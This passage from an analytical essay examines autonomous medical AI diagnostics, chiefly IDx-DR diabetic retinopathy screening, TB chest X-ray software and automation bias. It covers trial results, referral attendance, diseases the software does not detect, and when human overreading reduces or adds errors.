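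Comparing IDx-DR's accuracy with that of ophthalmologists also requires specificity, because a doctor who diagnoses retinopathy only when certain will miss more disease but raise fewer false alarms. The paper on IDx-DR's trial gives no specificity for the ophthalmologists.

In the handheld trial, the Wisconsin readers graded the same photographs as the software. The readers had a sensitivity of 67.2% and a specificity of 99.8%, compared with 79.6% and 88.4% for the software. In the 1,073 eyes analysed, the software found disease in about 39 more eyes than the readers did, but raised about 87 more false alarms. The readers might have matched its sensitivity if they had been equally willing to call doubtful eyes diseased.

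Still, the older studies are a reason to doubt that a routine eye examination detects 95% of cases. If it detects 73%, specialists who examine 90% of people find 65.7% of the disease, and the machine still finds more, at 75.2%. At equal attendance, the machine finds more whenever the specialist's sensitivity is below 83.5%. To find out whether it is, researchers would need to have ophthalmologists and the software examine the same patients and score both against a reading centre.

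### Young people in Baltimore

A specialist who finds retinopathy can start planning treatment during the same visit. After a positive result from a machine, the patient must make and keep another appointment. The formula therefore needs a fourth factor, the share of people with positive results who complete the referral. In the first example above, the machine detects 66.8% of the disease, so at least 43% of the people whose disease it detects must attend for more people with the disease to reach a specialist than under the old arrangement.

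*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial, ACCESS, that measured both testing and follow-up. The trial enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21 at two diabetes clinics in Baltimore. One group took the IDx-DR test during a clinic visit, although the FDA has not authorised it for people under 22. The other group received a referral to an optometrist or ophthalmologist and a scripted explanation of why the eye examination matters.

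All 81 people in the software group completed the test. In the referral group, 18 of 82 (22%) had an eye examination within six months.

The difference is far too large to be chance, and it shows how much easier it is to test people who are already at the clinic. It is weaker evidence about removing the human reader, because a clinic could also take photographs on the spot and send them to a person to grade. The 22% also understates testing under ordinary care, because the trial allowed only six months for testing and excluded anyone examined in the previous six months. *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop* describes a smaller difference in a paediatric setting, where testing rose from 49% to 95% after autonomous AI was introduced.

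Of the 25 people in the software group with a positive result, 16 (64%) saw an eye care provider within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the referral group, but the 64% covers only people who had just learned that they might have eye disease, while the 22% covers everyone in the referral group. Of all 81 people in the software group, 16 (20%) saw an eye care provider, about the same share as in the referral group.

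The software's advantage was in which people went for an examination. A retina specialist reviewed the software group's photographs, and the accuracy figures from that review imply that 10 of the 25 people with positive results had the disease and 15 did not. None of the 18 people examined in the referral group had it.

### Immediate results in Rwanda

A trial in Rwanda called RAIDERS tested whether people are more likely to attend if they get their results at once. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, software flagged 275 of the 827 people screened, and the researchers randomised those 275. One group received the software's result immediately, while the other waited three to five days for a person to grade the photographs.

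In the immediate group, 51.5% attended the eye clinic, compared with 39.6% in the delayed group. This comparison is much cleaner than the one in ACCESS because the software had selected both groups. But the result is less certain, because the confidence interval only just excludes no effect.

A human grader could also give immediate results, as Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026) point out in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*. Most programmes don't work that way, so software may still be the easier way to provide immediate results in practice.

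Their review pooled six studies and found that attendance was 24 percentage points higher with software. They translate this into one more completed referral for every four patients screened, but the studies measured attendance only among patients who were referred. If a quarter of those screened had positive results, each additional completed referral would take about 17 screenings.

Gains also varied widely around the average. The two largest, 42 points in ACCESS and 37 in another American study, came from comparing patients flagged by software with patients routinely referred by clinics. Patients in the second study were also phoned to book their appointments. Where about 40% or more of patients already attended, gains were 12 to 19 points.

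The table applies the attendance rates from three studies to the machine that finds 66.8% of the disease.

| Source of the attendance rate | Share who complete the referral | Share of all disease that reaches a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| ACCESS | 64% | 43% |
| Rwanda, immediate result | 51.5% | 34% |
| Rwanda, delayed result | 39.6% | 26% |
| Dow's American study (2023) | 35.5% | 24% |
| Specialist examines 30% of people | No referral needed | 28.5% |

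At the two lowest rates, fewer people with retinopathy would reach a specialist with the machine than under the old arrangement, although far more people would be tested. Dow's rate may be too low because the study counted only appointments at one university's eye institute.

### Uptake by race and income

At the start of ACCESS, 35 of the 164 participants had never had a diabetic eye examination. Of these, 63% were Black and 83% had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Of the other participants, 28% were Black and 37% had Medicaid. Everyone in the software group took the test, so that gap in testing closed. But it may have reappeared at follow-up, because the nine people who did not follow up a positive result were more likely to be Black and to have Medicaid. With only nine people, that difference could easily be chance.

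Larger studies have looked at whole health systems. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* includes a study of primary care patients at Johns Hopkins in 2019 and 2021, with about 5,500 patients a year in the group with autonomous software and 12,000 in the group without it. The study was not randomised, so the clinics with the software may have differed from the others in ways that also affected attendance. According to the paper on the handheld system, randomised trials and retrospective studies of the desktop version have shown that it reduces racial and ethnic disparities.

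The software can also widen the gap between clinics. Clinics that serve minority, rural and low-income patients have been slower to adopt it, according to the same paper, partly because they lack the money, space and staff for a desktop camera. If well-funded clinics get the test first, it may increase inequality across the country even if it reduces inequality within each clinic.

### A less sensitive test for poorer clinics

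Digital Diagnostics developed the handheld system to solve that problem, but it is less sensitive than the desktop version (81.5% compared with 87.2% per person). It missed 14 of the 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, mostly because the damage lay outside the smaller area it photographs. Abràmoff and his co-authors write that none of those 14 eyes needed immediate treatment. Patients at poorer clinics would still get a less sensitive test than patients elsewhere.

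The argument for the handheld system is that many patients now get no test. By the formula, it finds as much disease as the desktop system if clinics use it to test 7% more people. That seems easy to achieve with a cheaper camera.

Clinics already own thousands of these cameras and use them to send photographs to human readers, so many of their patients already have a test. The paper presents the cameras as a sign that the system would spread quickly, but in those clinics the software would replace a reader without reaching anyone new, and the 7% calculation would not apply. The software would have to be better than the readers, which it may be for sensitivity but not for false alarms.

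Autonomous software is not necessarily less accurate in poorer countries. *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* lists a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 88% in an Indian study of 5,029 people. For sight-threatening disease in Thailand's national programme, it lists a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. The reviewers could not pool the results of their six studies because too many lacked full counts or confidence intervals.

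A less sensitive test is easy to defend when patients would otherwise have no test, but less so when a health system could afford the better camera and buys the cheaper one because the formula permits it.

### Replacing specialists where people already see them

A test meant for people who never see a specialist may also attract people who do. In ACCESS, 85% of the software group said they were likely to choose the AI test next time, and 57% said they were likely to choose an examination by an eye care provider. If 1,000 people, 200 of them with retinopathy, switched from a specialist who detects 95% of cases to the machine in the example, the programme would find 167 cases instead of 190. Those who switched would also lose the specialist's check for other eye diseases.

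A programme can avoid that loss by using the software only for people who would otherwise go untested. If specialists kept examining 30% of people and the software tested another 50%, together they would find 70.3% of the disease, slightly more than the software would find by testing all 80%. But a clinic can't easily tell in advance who would keep an appointment with a specialist.

Replacement makes more sense where specialists have more patients than they can see. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) tested this at an eye hospital in Rangpur, Bangladesh, with three retina specialists. The trial randomised 105 clinic days, and eligible people with diabetes who came on any of them took the IDx-DR test. On control days, everyone eligible also saw a specialist. On intervention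 days, those with negative results went home with advice to have a general eye examination in three months.

On days when the software's results were used, the clinic completed 1.59 visits by people with diabetes per specialist hour, compared with 1.14 on control days. Specialists saw about 1.12 people with diabetes an hour in both groups. The difference came from 331 cases that were closed because the person didn't need a specialist, so other people could take those places.

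Against a human grader, the software's sensitivity was 93.9% and its specificity 84.0%, which suggests that about six of the 331 closed cases had disease the grader would have referred. For a hospital with too few specialists, freeing 331 places may well be worth that risk, particularly with another examination in three months. A clinic with empty appointments would take the same risk without needing the freed places. Abràmoff is an author of both this trial and ACCESS, and both list Digital Diagnostics among his affiliations.

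### Finding disease that nobody treats

Screening prevents blindness only if patients with serious disease receive treatment. According to Innolitics, the FDA requires IDx-DR's labelling to warn that the device does not treat retinopathy and that follow-up care is critical. In Rwanda, nearly half of the people who received an immediate positive result did not attend follow-up care.

In Bangladesh, the hospital completed more visits but did not schedule more treatment. It scheduled an average of 0.61 treatments a day for diabetic eye disease when it used the software's results and 0.70 on control days, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of these trials measured whether patients kept their sight.

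More testing doesn't have to overwhelm the specialists who provide treatment. In the example of 1,000 people, the machine finds 134 people with retinopathy. At a specificity of 90%, it also raises 61 false alarms, and another 32 people get no result. That makes 227 referrals, fewer than the 300 examinations specialists did before. If people with retinopathy attended at the Rwandan rate of 51.5%, 69 would reach a specialist, compared with 57 under the old arrangement.

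*Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* is the protocol for a trial of 2,364 people that will measure this step more directly. One group gets the software's result and counselling immediately, and the other gets a phone call after human grading, typically two to four weeks later. The main outcome is the share of people who truly have referable retinopathy and attend the eye clinic, so referring healthy people does not improve the result.

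## Disease the system was not built to find

IDx-DR checks retinal photographs only for diabetic retinopathy, so a person with diabetes can receive a correct negative result while glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, is slowly damaging their sight. A human grader looking for retinopathy may notice that the optic nerve, which appears in the same photographs, looks damaged. Glaucoma is a non-target disease for IDx-DR, meaning one that is visible in the image or present in the patient but that the system does not report.

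### How accuracy studies count a patient with glaucoma

IDx-DR's main trial classified anyone with glaucoma but no retinopathy as disease-free. A negative result for that person counted as correct and raised the software's specificity, while a positive result would have counted as a false positive.

A false alarm is sometimes useful because the patient has a different disease that needs attention. In *AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Dow, Khan and colleagues compared IDx-DR's results with examinations by retina specialists at Stanford. One patient whom the software flagged had no diabetic retinopathy but did have a branch retinal vein occlusion, a blocked vein that causes bleeding in part of the retina. The study counted the referral as a false positive even though the patient needed a specialist.

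A full eye examination doesn't show how often the software misses other diseases if researchers compare only retinopathy grades. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) had ophthalmologists examine patients at a German diabetes hospital through dilated pupils, but scored the software only on retinopathy grading. In *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, two retina specialists agreed with IDx-DR about all 795 patients it had classed as free of retinopathy, but any number of those patients could have had another disease.

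### What graders notice besides retinopathy

Two American programmes that screen people with diabetes for retinopathy also recorded the other diseases visible in their photographs. *Implementation and sustainment of a statewide telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening network* covers 10,540 adequate examinations at safety-net clinics, which serve people with little access to care. *Findings from a Statewide Teleretina Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program in Arkansas* covers 645 patients.

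| Finding | Typical sign in the photograph | Safety-net clinics | Arkansas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected glaucoma | Enlarged hollow in the optic disc | 2.5% | 10.9% |
| Macular degeneration (age-related damage to the centre of the retina) | Yellow deposits, scarring or bleeding | 5.0% (suspected) | 2.6% |
| Blocked blood vessel | Bleeding, often in one part of the retina | 0.6% | No separate figure |
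| Swollen optic nerve | Blurred edge of the optic disc | No separate figure | 2.6% |
| Naevus (a pigmented spot that occasionally becomes a melanoma) | Dark patch | No separate figure | 2.2% |
| Any other eye disease or finding | | 11.5% | 38.1% |

Part of the gap between the totals probably comes from what the graders recorded. The Arkansas total includes 71 patients with hypertensive retinopathy (retinal damage from high blood pressure) and 67 with cataracts. Arkansas also had four times the rate of suspected glaucoma, which may be because its patients differed or because its graders were quicker to suspect it.

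Graders at the safety-net clinics recorded 798 findings of suspected glaucoma or suspected macular degeneration, about as many as the 753 cases of moderate or worse retinopathy. Many of the people with these suspected diseases may have turned out to be healthy, but software that reports only retinopathy would leave out a large share of what the graders thought worth recording.

Some of those findings matter more than others. A swollen optic nerve can be a sign of dangerous pressure inside the skull. But an analysis of records from Auckland's screening programme found only three other diseases important enough to look for systematically: severe hypertensive retinopathy, vein occlusion and macular degeneration. *A multi-centre prospective evaluation of THEIA™ to detect diabetic retinopathy*, which cites the analysis, tested a retinopathy program in New Zealand.

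### Which diseases the software refers by accident

Retinopathy software may react to bleeding in the retina whatever the cause. THEIA flagged three patients with vein occlusions as having significant retinopathy. In their trial report, its developers also expect it to flag severe hypertensive retinopathy and many cases of advanced macular degeneration, which would cover much of Auckland's list. It cannot reliably identify glaucoma or macular degeneration in general.

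In *Ocular biomarkers*, researchers in Perth ran three retinopathy algorithms on photographs of 433 people with high blood pressure. The algorithms wrongly flagged 29 people who did not have diabetes, but 28 of them had some other clinically useful finding. In *AI in the Shadows*, the program Medios AI flagged ten cancer patients for diabetic retinopathy, but eight of them had retinal damage from leukaemia instead. Programs like these would refer such patients to an eye specialist, but for the wrong disease.

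No study appears to have counted how many patients with other diseases are cleared by the autonomous systems on the American market. IDx-DR detects only signs of diabetic damage, so it would probably often miss glaucoma, naevi and early macular degeneration.

The quality check catches some cataracts. IDx-DR could not analyse images from 61% of the 18 patients in Hunfeld's study whose cataracts obscured the right retina. The device's label lists a possible cataract as one reason to refer patients who get no result.

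Human graders also miss disease when they have only these photographs, which leave out much of the retina. They also cannot measure eye pressure or test side vision from the photographs, and both tests help diagnose glaucoma.

### The eye examination that the label assumes

According to IDx-DR's label, which Innolitics reproduces, "Patients should not rely on IDx-DR for detection of any other disease." The label also advises people with diabetes to have an eye care provider screen them for glaucoma, because they may be at higher risk. The FDA requires every device of this type to carry a warning against screening for conditions beyond its authorised use.

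The agency expected patients to keep seeing an eye professional "as usual" for other conditions. The American Diabetes Association's 2017 position statement, which Dow and colleagues cite, likewise recommends a dilated examination by an eye care provider every one to two years. According to Hunfeld and colleagues, Germany's national guideline still recommends a dilated examination as the standard way to screen for retinopathy itself.

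But the people who gain most from a test at the family doctor's office are those who skip these examinations, so they are the least likely to have their other diseases found.

A negative result could lower attendance further if patients take it to mean that their eyes are healthy. Evidence for this false reassurance is limited. ACCESS, the Baltimore trial, asked participants which test they would choose next time but did not follow them to see what they did.

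### Other eye disease among 10,000 people

Suppose 10,000 people with diabetes have their retinas photographed, and 800 of them (8%) have another eye disease that needs treatment or monitoring. The rate is an assumption, set below the safety-net clinics' 11.5% because some of those findings were probably harmless or mistaken. Suppose also that:

- a human grader notices 60% of these diseases in the photographs
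- the software refers 20% of the people who have them
- 20% of people have a full eye examination anyway, the low American rate given in The Ophthalmologist's *AI Boosts Diabetic Eye Care Access*, and it always finds the disease
- everyone who receives a referral attends

The software could reach its 20% referral rate with almost no ability to recognise other diseases. If 10% of the group have more than mild retinopathy, IDx-DR would refer about 18% of the whole group at the accuracy measured in its main trial.

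| People with another eye disease found, out of 800 | Usual examinations continue | Half of those with a negative result skip their usual examination |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 160 | Not applicable |
| Software | 288 | 224 |
| Human grader | 544 | 512 |

A programme that replaces its graders with the software would find 256 fewer people with other eye diseases. That figure depends on a guess about how many of these cases graders detect, but even if they detected only 40%, they would find 128 more than the software.

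A clinic that previously offered no screening would find 128 more people with other eye diseases. That gain halves if half of the people with negative results skip their usual examination, and disappears if they all do. Skipped examinations can do more harm where examinations are common. If half of the 10,000 people normally had one, and half of those with negative results skipped it, the clinic would find 320 people with other eye diseases, compared with 400 without screening.

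### Lung cancer and heart failure in tuberculosis screening

In a tuberculosis programme, other chest diseases can outnumber tuberculosis. *If not TB, what could it be?* describes how radiologists reread 1,123 X-rays that field readers in Kenya's 2016 tuberculosis survey had called abnormal. They found an enlarged heart on 23.1% and active tuberculosis on 3.6%. Many of the patients with enlarged hearts may not have needed urgent care, because only 1.5% of the X-rays showed an enlarged heart with signs of heart failure.

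Healthier groups have fewer serious findings. *Tuberculosis screening during the 2015 European refugee crisis* reports abnormalities unrelated to infectious tuberculosis in 54 of 705 people (8%). Twenty of the 54 had traces of an old infection, and 11 had bone abnormalities ranging from a curved spine to untreated fractures.

*Detection of other pathologies when utilising computer-assisted digital solutions for TB screening* (Sebastian, Olaru and colleagues, 2024) tested three products on 517 abnormal X-rays from German hospital patients who had other diseases but not tuberculosis. Each product gives a tuberculosis score and separate scores for findings such as nodules and fluid around the lungs.

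| | INSIGHT CXR | qXR | DrAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays flagged as abnormal for any reason | 97% | 94% | 87% |
| X-rays flagged as possible tuberculosis | 24% | 29% | 2% |
| Lung cancers or metastases called normal (of 59) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Heart failure patients whose enlarged heart or fluid it missed (of 29) | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Sebastian and colleagues conclude that these results ease the ethical concern about missing other diseases, but that holds only if a programme acts on every score. A programme that used only DrAID's tuberculosis score would send 505 of the 517 patients home. An accuracy study would count all 505 as correct negatives, which is why DrAID has the highest specificity for tuberculosis of the three, at 98%.

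The sample also favours the software. Every X-ray was visibly abnormal to an expert radiologist, and most had several abnormalities, so a small early tumour could be harder to find than the disease in these images. Because the study included no normal X-rays, a program that called every X-ray abnormal would have had a perfect score, and the study could not measure how many healthy people the products would flag.

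CAD4TB is calibrated to detect only tuberculosis. *Incidental radiological findings during clinical tuberculosis screening in Lesotho and South Africa* (Glaser, Bosman and colleagues, 2023) describes a 59-year-old woman with a cough whose X-ray scored about 16, below the threshold of 28. A radiologist in Switzerland saw a probable arteriovenous malformation, an abnormal connection between blood vessels in the lung that can lead to a stroke or brain abscess. If the programme had used the software alone, nobody would have noticed the abnormality.

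The radiologist's finding did not help her much either. When the researchers interviewed her later, she remembered only that she did not have tuberculosis or COVID-19. Her cough had gone and she had sought no further treatment. This is only one case, but it shows how a patient can remember a negative test for one disease as an all-clear.

Three other patients scored above the threshold, but their sputum tests found no tuberculosis. They had a collapsed lung, badly damaged airways and a probable fungal growth. A programme that stops after a negative sputum test would send such patients home even though the software had flagged their X-rays. *Assessment of non-tuberculosis abnormalities on digital chest x-rays with high CAD4TB scores* also found fluid around the lungs, enlarged hearts and suspected cancers among people with high scores but no confirmed tuberculosis. Glaser and colleagues suggest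 considering these patients for further referral, depending on their symptoms.

### A normal X-ray in a patient who still needs a scan

ChestLink searches for 75 abnormalities before it reports an X-ray as normal, so its negative result covers far more than a low tuberculosis score does. If an X-ray shows a lung tumour but no tuberculosis, a negative result is correct for a tuberculosis program but an error for ChestLink.

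Adding detectors to the software cannot reveal a tumour that the X-ray does not show, so a smoker with a cough and weight loss might still need a CT scan. Nash and colleagues note that British rules require a report to include the implications of the result, which depend on why the doctor requested the X-ray. Their proposed workflow lets that doctor ask a radiologist to review an X-ray the software has reported as normal. A hospital could go further and exclude X-rays requested for suspected cancer from automatic reporting.

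The skin cancer software DERM assesses only the lesion in the photograph, so it cannot find a melanoma elsewhere on the body. A dermatologist might find one when examining the patient in person, but not when reading the same photographs.

### Adding more diseases to the software

Some developers have built retinal software that checks for several diseases. *Validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence–based diagnostic system for holistic maculopathy screening* tested one system on retinal photographs of 2,839 people from workplace health checks.

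| Disease | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | 93.8% | 95.7% |
| Naevus | 86.7% | 90.7% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 81.1% | 94.8% |
| Glaucoma | 53.6% | 95.7% |

The result for macular degeneration is encouraging, and *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence algorithms* reports a similar one for UPRETINA, which checks for five diseases. The evidence for glaucoma is weaker. *Evaluating real-world performance of an automated offline glaucoma AI* reports that a separate program for smartphone photographs detected 91% of patients with glaucoma or a suspicious optic disc. But 75 of the study's 129 patients with definite glaucoma had advanced disease, which is easier to see than the early disease that screening is meant to catch.

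Each added disease also brings false alarms. If 250 of 10,000 people have glaucoma, the workplace system would detect 134 of them and wrongly flag about 420 others. Its naevus detector would wrongly flag roughly 900 people, and most naevi never become cancer.

Proving the added detectors work would take large trials. The FDA requires accuracy figures for each result a device reports. A trial of 900 people, the size of IDx-DR's, would include only about 22 with glaucoma if 2.5% had it, so each missed case would lower the measured sensitivity by more than four percentage points.

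A program that is better at telling diseases apart may make fewer of the accidental referrals that catch diseases it was not built to find. In Perth, the algorithms designed to screen for fewer diseases picked up more of the diseases they were not designed to find. If developers train retinopathy software to ignore bleeding from other causes, its specificity will improve, but it may fail to refer a patient with a vein occlusion.

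### Clearer results and occasional human reading

The easiest remedy is to word the result precisely. "No sign of more than mild diabetic retinopathy; this test did not check for glaucoma or other eye diseases" is harder to misunderstand than "normal". The FDA's warnings appear in the labelling, so the patient may depend on a doctor to pass them on. Researchers do not appear to have tested whether clearer wording persuades more people to have a full examination.

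A programme could also have a person read everyone's photographs every few years. For 10,000 people, a three-year cycle would mean about 3,300 readings a year. This schedule could work for glaucoma and early macular degeneration, which usually progress slowly, but a swollen optic nerve or a vein occlusion may need attention long before the next reading.

Dow and colleagues propose that a specialist reread only the photographs that IDx-DR flags or cannot grade. The specialist could then correct the diagnosis for someone with a vein occlusion, but nobody would look for other diseases in patients the software clears.

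Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that software calls normal, to check its performance. The same method would work for eye screening, but it would help few patients directly. In the example of 10,000 people, the software gives negative results to 640 people with another eye disease. A 5% sample would include about 32 of them, and a grader would notice the disease in about 19. The programme could then estimate how many cases it was missing among the rest and decide whether more human reading was worth the cost.

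## Whether a human check makes the result safer

Overreading every case could correct many more errors than reading a random sample. But the reader can also overrule the machine when it is right, which would add errors.

### When an overread removes more errors than it adds

Let E be the share of the machine's results that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reader corrects, and w the share of correct results that the reader wrongly overturns. The overread reduces the number of errors only if

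E × c > (1 − E) × w

Suppose a machine reads 10,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong. A clinician then checks them all, corrects half of the 200 errors and wrongly overturns 1% of the 9,800 correct results. This removes 100 errors but adds 98, so checking 10,000 cases lowers the number of errors from 200 to 198. The table starts with this example and changes one number at a time.

| Machine's error rate (E) | Errors corrected (c) | Correct results overturned (w) | Errors before overread | Errors after overread |
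|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 200 | 198 |
| 1% | 50% | 1% | 100 | 149 |
| 5% | 50% | 1% | 500 | 345 |
| 2% | 25% | 1% | 200 | 248 |
| 2% | 80% | 1% | 200 | 138 |
| 2% | 50% | 0.5% | 200 | 149 |
| 2% | 50% | 3% | 200 | 394 |

When a program is more accurate, the clinician checking it has fewer errors to correct and more correct results to change by mistake. A clinician whose checks improve a mediocre program's results can therefore make a good program's results worse.

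The formula counts all errors equally, but some may do more harm than others. When the machine has reported a case as normal, each correction finds a missed disease and each wrongly overturned result is a false alarm. If finding one missed disease is worth k false alarms, the condition becomes k × E × c > (1 − E) × w. In PRAIM, the German mammography study, reading the mammograms that the software had classed as normal caused about 67 false alarms for each cancer found. These readings did more harm than good if all errors count equally, but they were worthwhile under Fan and colleagues' weighting of 162 to 1.

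### Radiologists who follow a wrong suggestion

The share of a machine's errors that a reader corrects depends partly on whether the machine's answer sways them. In Bogun's ECG study, physicians corrected the computer's error for about three patients in four. Radiologists did much worse in the experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023).

Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a rating of how suspicious it looks. With each mammogram they saw a category that they believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table combines the two results in those proportions.

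| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

A reader who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. Only the very experienced radiologists did better, and only slightly. They corrected 46% of the wrong suggestions but also changed 18% of the right ones. If the program were wrong only 2% of the time, readers like these would add far more errors than they removed.

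That calculation is too harsh on the radiologists, because choosing a neighbouring BI-RADS category may not change a woman's care. The experiment also compared mammograms with correct suggestions to mammograms with incorrect ones, so it does not show how many of the same mistakes the radiologists would have made without a suggestion.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers saw nothing suspicious in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 of 30 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 of 30 for very experienced readers. With only a few readers in each group, the study is weak evidence that experience gives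 full protection.

### Radiologists who misjudge what the AI adds

People can also trust a machine too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and misunderstood what the predictions added to their own reading.

In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether a radiologist saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart. The reference standard was the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI used only the X-ray, but it agreed with that standard more closely than 78% of the radiologists did.

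Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates towards the AI's but did not make the estimates more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced accuracy when the AI was unsure.

Agarwal and colleagues fitted a statistical model to explain this. In the model, a perfect reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both their own reading and whatever the AI adds to it. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence only 0.26. They also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although it had analysed the same X-ray.

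Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 20%, and the AI puts it at 40%. Because 40% is well above the 10% average, the radiologist takes it as new evidence of disease and, under the fitted model, raises the estimate to about 32%. But if the AI is reacting to the same shadow, its figure adds little information. In the experiment, radiologists raised their estimates on average when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, although a correct calculation would have lowered them.

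A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, and the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the X-rays, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The participants' training consisted of instructions, a video and 50 examples, so more practice with the AI might have helped.

Physicians gained more from AI in a study by Imagen Technologies, the AI's maker. In *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities* (Anderson, Tarder-Stoll and colleagues, 2024), 24 physicians read 238 chest X-rays with and without a program that draws boxes around suspicious areas. With the program, their sensitivity rose from 75.7% to 85.6% and their specificity from 84.3% to 87.0%. Most of the physicians were not radiologists, and they had more to gain. The program alone reached 90.8% sensitivity and 88.7% specificity, but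 on a different set of X-rays, so the study cannot show whether physicians using the program did better than the program alone.

### AI alone compared with clinicians using it

Much of the research is about whether AI improves a clinician's work. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer imaging in which AI raised readers' sensitivity from 67% to 79% and their specificity from 82% to 87%. A hospital deciding whether to release AI results unread needs to know instead whether a clinician's check improves them.

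*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone by 0.23 (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate than the people, but the combination beat both by 0.46 when the people were more accurate.

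In one of the experiments, which involved detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, which involved identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

The participants included students and online workers as well as doctors, so the averages do not apply directly to radiology. Two recent studies of medical images compared all three arrangements. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (2025) tested three radiologists on children's X-rays for intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides inside the next. *Development and clinical validation of an artificial intelligence based model* (2026) tested physicians on thyroid nodules,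 lumps in a neck gland that are occasionally cancerous.

| Task and measure | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel X-rays, sensitivity | 49.7% | 81.7% | 47.6% |
| Bowel X-rays, specificity | 77.1% | 81.7% | 93% |
| Thyroid nodules, accuracy | 70.5% | 86.2% | 84.5% |

The physicians reading thyroid nodules did about as well as the AI once they could see its results, so their check added nothing measurable. In bowel X-rays of 100 children, 20 of them with the condition, the AI alone would miss 4 cases and raise 15 false alarms, while radiologists using it would miss 10 and raise 6. The radiologists would make fewer errors in total but miss more cases, which is the more dangerous error because a trapped bowel can lose its blood supply.

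Evidence from tasks other than image reading is mixed. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (2026) reviews a randomised trial with written cases, in which 50 clinicians reasoned no better with the language model GPT-4 than with conventional resources. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians named the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of simulated consultations with AI and 62.3% without it. Both results are about AI helping clinicians, so they don't show how well a clinician would catch an AI's mistakes on an X-ray.

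### Independent readers and arbitration

If a reader judges the image before seeing the machine's result, the result cannot influence that judgment. Another person can then settle any disagreement between the reader and the machine, much as a consensus conference does in European breast screening.

Suppose the machine is wrong in 200 of 10,000 cases and the reader in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated. Both are wrong in 20 cases, and they disagree in 1,160. If the arbitrator settles 90% of the disagreements correctly, the other 116 are errors. Adding the 20 shared errors gives 136, compared with 200 for the machine alone. Even a reader who makes five times as many errors as the machine can therefore be useful, because the arbitrator removes most of the reader's mistakes.

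A human check helps less if the same cases mislead both the machine and the reader. If both are wrong in 100 cases instead of 20, the final number of errors is 200, and the extra work brings no benefit. Such an overlap occurred in Copenhagen, where ChestLink missed pneumonia on an X-ray that the hospital had also reported as normal.

Breast screening offers some support for keeping the first judgment independent. In PRAIM, the safety net alerted radiologists only after they had made their own first judgment, and it still helped them find cancers. In ScreenTrustCAD, software successfully replaced a second radiologist. These results show that software can correct or replace a radiologist, but they do not directly show that radiologists correct the software's errors.

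### Patient history and unusual cases

A human check is more useful when the reader knows something the AI does not. In Agarwal's experiment, the clinical history brought radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the reference standard. For example, a cloudy area on a chest X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is more likely if the patient has a persistent cough, and cancer is more likely if not. Studies that withhold the history, such as the one by Anderson and colleagues, may therefore underestimate what a radiologist could add in a hospital. However, the history did not make Agarwal's radiologists noticeably better at using the AI's predictions.

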